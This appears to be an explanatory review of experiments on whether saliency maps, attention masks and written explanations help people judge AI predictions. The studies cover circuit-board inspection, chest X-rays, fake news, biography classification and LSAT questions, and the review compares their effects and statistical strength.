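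The maps may also have made some wrong advice more convincing to the radiologists. With maps, they flagged about 23% of the healthy X-rays instead of 32%, a real improvement, but they did not get better at dismissing the model's own false alarms. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so both must have caught at least two thirds of those the model had missed. Given how often each group overruled the model overall, they can then have dismissed at most 52% of the false alarms without maps and at most 40% with them. Only three X-rays produced false alarms, so the difference may be due to those particular images, but there is no sign that marking a suspicious shadow helped anyone see that it was harmless.

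### How solid the factory result is

The factory sample was small because only 56 workers were available on the shift. Six didn't finish in time, and Senoner and colleagues excluded two who had approved every board. For the remaining 48, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in balanced accuracy is about 3 to 12 percentage points. Even the low end is more than one might expect a fairly informative mask to add.

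The researchers used one-sided tests for several comparisons, but the conclusions don't depend on this choice. A one-sided test detects a difference only in the predicted direction, which halves the *p*-value when the result goes that way. For the overruling of wrong predictions, the published *p* of 0.007 would become about 0.014 in a two-sided test. The gains in balanced accuracy were significant in two-sided tests in both experiments (*p* = 0.001 for the workers and 0.01 for the radiologists).

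Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task with crowdworkers who had no experience inspecting circuit boards. Maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points. The gain in balanced accuracy was slightly smaller than the factory workers' 7.7 points, but chance could easily explain the difference. Factory experience seems to have added little to the value of the maps, probably because anyone can compare a marked spot with the same spot on a faultless board.

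These maps differed from attention masks. They marked deviations from a faultless board, so a coloured patch gave workers a second piece of advice by showing where the fault was likely to be if there was one. Senoner and colleagues argue that the maps contained no extra information from the model's point of view, since both groups saw the same score. But the score didn't show workers where to look. Also, no group saw only the map, so the workers may have benefited from a faster search without learning anything about the model's reasons. This distinction doesn't matter to a factory that wants fewer faulty boards, but it matters to the argument that masks help by exposing bad grounds for a prediction.

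Other evidence from experts is weaker. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts were 81.7% accurate with heat maps and 75% without them. Both groups could already see which concepts the model had detected and correct them. The study was small, and its one-sided *p* of 0.09 corresponds to about 0.18 in a two-sided test. Senoner and colleagues also cite a 1.5-point gain from explanations in the trial of clinicians with biased models, and suggest that the biased predictions may have reduced trust in the good ones.

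### When more or less trust looks like better judgment

Shading words could have produced most of the well-known gain that Lai and Tan found with fake hotel reviews just by persuading workers to follow more of the classifier's predictions, even at random, because the classifier was 87% accurate. Unaided workers did no better than guessing, so they had little basis for deciding whether a shaded word was a good reason to call a review fake. Workers who said the hints were useful were more accurate than those who didn't, but this would also happen if they had simply followed the classifier more often. Showing two similar labelled reviews with the prediction raised accuracy by almost eight points, about three fewer than shading did, so shading wasn't necessary for a large gain.

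A mask can also reduce trust without improving judgment. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested masks made from real attention weights. Participants worked through a queue of news stories, half of them fake, and shared 12 that they believed were true. They could click to see the verdict of an AI assistant that was right 75% of the time. For one group, the display also shaded words in headlines and articles by attention weight.

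This group agreed with the assistant on 51% of stories, compared with about 70% in the groups with no explanation or with other kinds. Mohseni and colleagues consider the lower trust appropriate because the masks showed that the assistant relied on keywords. Most of the group noticed this. When describing how the assistant worked, 63.5% mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw no explanation.

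But an assistant that relies on keywords and is right 75% of the time is still worth listening to. People without explanations guessed that it was right 53% of the time, which was already too low, and people with attention masks guessed 46%. If people can't tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones, they will be right 60% of the time when they agree with 70% of its verdicts, and about 50% of the time when they agree with 51%.

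The measure of agreement is also hard to interpret, because a story counted as agreement only if the participant had opened the assistant's verdict and agreed with it. People who ignored the assistant therefore appeared to disagree with it. The group with attention masks used the assistant less than the group with every kind of explanation, which may explain part of the drop.

Mohseni and colleagues found that 75% of the stories shared by people who saw all the explanations together were true, compared with 68% for people with no assistant. Adding the explanations to the assistant's verdict brought no significant improvement. They did not test whether attention masks alone improved what people shared.

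### Predicting when a system will fail

Attention maps gave more encouraging results in a different task. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) used a system that answers questions about photographs, such as what some girls are skating inside. The system divides the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and gives each cell an attention weight that depends on the question. Participants saw the photograph and the question, and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. Most groups also saw an explanation, such as a map of the attention weights, outlines of the objects with the most attention, or a short text based on them.

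The study had 90 participants in six groups, who made more than 10,000 predictions. People with explanations were better at predicting the system's failures (*p* < 0.0001), but their predictions were not significantly different when the system was right (*p* = 0.061). These *p*-values are too low, because the test treated each person's many predictions as independent. After each prediction, people also saw the correct answer and the system's five most likely answers, so they could learn what its failures looked like.

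The participants had not seen the system's answer when they made their prediction, so the attention map was one of their few clues to that answer, whereas a person taking advice already has it. The experiment is evidence that people can notice when attention goes to the wrong place, but not that noticing it improves their own decisions. Ratings were a poor guide here too, since people who found an explanation more helpful made worse predictions when the system was wrong.

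Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of how people draw such conclusions. They propose that people start by assuming that the AI will see what they see. When a map appears, they compare it with the map they would draw themselves to justify each possible answer. In symbols, the probability that a person gives to the AI choosing answer *c* after seeing the map is proportional to

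*P*(*c*) *·* *λe*^(−*λ*(1 − *s*)),

where *P*(*c*) is the probability they gave to that answer before seeing the map. The similarity *s* is 1 if the map matches the one they would draw for *c* and 0 if the two don't overlap. The constant *λ* sets how strongly a mismatch counts against an answer.

Suppose someone is 70% sure that the AI will call an object a toaster and 30% sure that it will call it a quill. The map has a similarity of 0.4 to the one they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one they would draw for a quill. If *λ* is 3, their confidence that the AI will say "toaster" falls from 70% to 41%.

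To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked people which of two labels a classifier had given to each of 89 photographs, 59 of which it had misclassified. Other participants drew the regions that would justify each label. Without maps, people expected the classifier to choose the true label 73% of the time. Maps made their guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate where the classifier was wrong and about three points less accurate where it was right. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86). Much of that correlation may come from people's beliefs before they saw a map, which the researchers measured on the same photographs. Still, including the map comparison significantly improved the predictions.

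According to the theory, a map can change someone's mind only if they would draw different maps for the competing answers. A map can distinguish a toaster from a quill because they occupy different parts of a photograph. Two breeds of dog would occupy the same part, which fits the finding that heat maps didn't help people check breed labels. For a toxic comment, most people would presumably highlight the same insult whether they thought 40% or 60% of readers would object to it. The participants in this experiment were also predicting the classifier's label without seeing it, so the theory still needs to be tested on people who are taking advice.

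### Easy and hard decisions

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, directly tested whether highlighting helps more when a decision is easier. They asked 200 people to decide whether a short biography described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The prediction of a simple word-counting classifier appeared above the text. For about half the participants, LIME also highlighted the words that counted most strongly for and against the prediction.

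The analysis used 14 biographies that the classifier had got wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how hard each one was by how much unaided people disagreed about it:

*difficulty* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8,

where *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer. Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions.

People accepted wrong predictions more often as difficulty rose. Highlighting reduced this overreliance on the easiest biographies, but its benefit shrank as they became harder (*p* = 0.039). By the published estimates, the benefit disappeared at a difficulty of roughly 0.5, where about 60% of unaided people chose the same profession. On the hardest biographies, people with highlighting accepted wrong predictions slightly more often than people without it.

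The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The difficulty scores clustered between 0.4 and 0.5, so few of the 14 biographies were easy. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the difference between people with and without highlighting was not significant in any group. The corresponding pattern in accuracy was not significant either (*p* = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also did not analyse the biographies that the classifier got right, which matters because highlighting that makes people more sceptical could also lead them to reject good advice.

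Even on easy biographies, people who saw highlighting did worse than people who saw no prediction. The highlighting only reduced the harm done by wrong advice. This could still be worthwhile for the use Zhang and colleagues suggest, where a platform needs a model to process many simple cases and wants people to catch its obvious mistakes. It offers little to someone who wants help with a hard case.

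### A warning that people overlooked

A mask can contain a useful warning that nobody notices. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions with a model's help. Half classified biographies into the same five professions, and half judged whether a person's income was above $50,000. Each person answered 16 cases alone and then again with advice. For eight cases, they saw the influential features (highlighted words for biographies and a bar chart for incomes). For the other eight, they saw two similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

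Both kinds of explanation contained signs that a prediction might be wrong. In some feature explanations, the evidence for and against the prediction was nearly balanced. In some pairs of similar cases, the model had got both wrong. The published counts for the two tasks together give the following totals:

| | Evidence nearly balanced | Both similar cases wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared with wrong predictions | 41 of 78 (53%) | 23 of 78 (29%) |
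| Appeared with right predictions | 23 of 130 (18%) | 0 of 130 |
| Person correct when it appeared with a wrong prediction | 9 of 41 (22%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |

Balanced evidence was about three times as common with wrong predictions as with right ones, so it was a useful warning. But people hardly used it. They were correct on 22% of the wrong predictions that came with this warning and on 19% of those that came without it. Only a few participants ever mentioned such a pattern. By contrast, they readily understood that a model which had failed on two similar cases might be failing again. (Chen and colleagues chose these signs after listening to the participants, so the counts describe this experiment better than they predict the next one.)

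With feature explanations, people were correct on only 16 of the 78 decisions where the model was wrong, compared with 31 when they had answered the same cases alone. With similar cases as the explanation, the number barely fell, from 38 to 34. The experiment had no condition with the prediction alone, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the feature explanations and how much from the wrong advice.

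The recordings do suggest ways the highlighting contributed. One participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. In ten cases, people with highlighted biographies gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. In three, they were unsure of their own answer, and in three others, they found the highlighting reasonable. In the remaining four, they disagreed with the highlighting, for instance because the marked words seemed meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway.

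### Showing where but not how

A mask marks the evidence but leaves out the reasoning from the evidence to the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared heat maps with written explanations on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. The researchers made the maps by covering small squares of each image and measuring how much the model's score changed.

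In one experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each tried ten puzzles. Four of the groups received advice from a model that was right on six of the ten. Students without advice solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups with advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Heat maps, written explanations and probabilities for each option made no significant difference compared with the prediction alone, though the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit because the groups were small. In an earlier experiment with 27 students, the students' accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

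On questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, written explanations from ChatGPT-5 had a large effect:

| Shown with the prediction | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

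The model was right on 60% of these questions, so students with its written explanations did better than the model alone. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong predictions, so one of them is probably an error. But the 24-point gain in accuracy is too large for the finding to depend on that statistic.

But adding reasoning isn't enough. On the puzzles, students with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong predictions, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences could be due to chance. In the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues, written explanations made people agree more with correct advice but did not help them overrule wrong advice.

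One likely difference is that a reader can check each step of an LSAT explanation against the text of the question. Cohen and colleagues point out that on the puzzles, the reader has to translate words back into shapes. Whether a car's price is fair depends on the market, which the photographs and specifications don't show. Cohen and colleagues warn that their two tasks also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

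### Which conditions matter

Researchers have proposed several conditions for a mask to help: the marked area must contain enough to determine the answer, the person must know enough to judge that area, and checking it must take little effort. This table gives a rough comparison of the experiments, and its two middle columns are judgments about each task, not measurements.

| Task | Does the marked place settle the answer? | Could people judge it themselves? | Effect of the mask on catching errors |
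|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Usually | Yes, with a faultless board for comparison | Clear gain |
| Easy biographies | Often | Yes | Probable gain |
| Hard biographies | No | Only partly | No gain |
| Chest X-rays | Sometimes | Partly | No gain |
| Legal contracts | No, the passage needs interpretation | Partly | No gain |
| Fake hotel reviews | No | No | No clear gain |
| Visual puzzles | No | Rarely | No clear gain |

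Masks seem to help when people can judge the particular case in front of them. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin that is consistent with this. Explanations of how much each feature contributed led participants to rely on the model more appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew little about. Professional expertise doesn't explain the pattern, since crowdworkers benefited from the circuit-board maps almost as much as factory workers did, while radiologists and people in legal jobs caught no more errors with masks than without.

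An explanation probably has to take little effort to inspect if it is to help people, but that isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. On the more complex mazes, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when they made its answer easy to verify. Checking whether a marked route runs into a wall is much faster than solving the maze. People who guessed ages from photographs could inspect a heat map in a second or two, but it didn't measurably help them, because looking at someone's wrinkles doesn't reveal whether they are 45 or 52.

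Masks are therefore most likely to help with tasks where the evidence is hard to find but easy to judge once found. One example is spotting a missing component on a crowded circuit board. Another would be checking whether a very long comment contains even one insult. When the task is to predict how many readers would find a comment toxic, the evidence tends to be easy to find but hard to judge.

Chest X-rays fall between the two. A map can direct a radiologist to a small lesion they might have overlooked, but if the model has marked a harmless shadow, the radiologist still has to decide what the shadow is.
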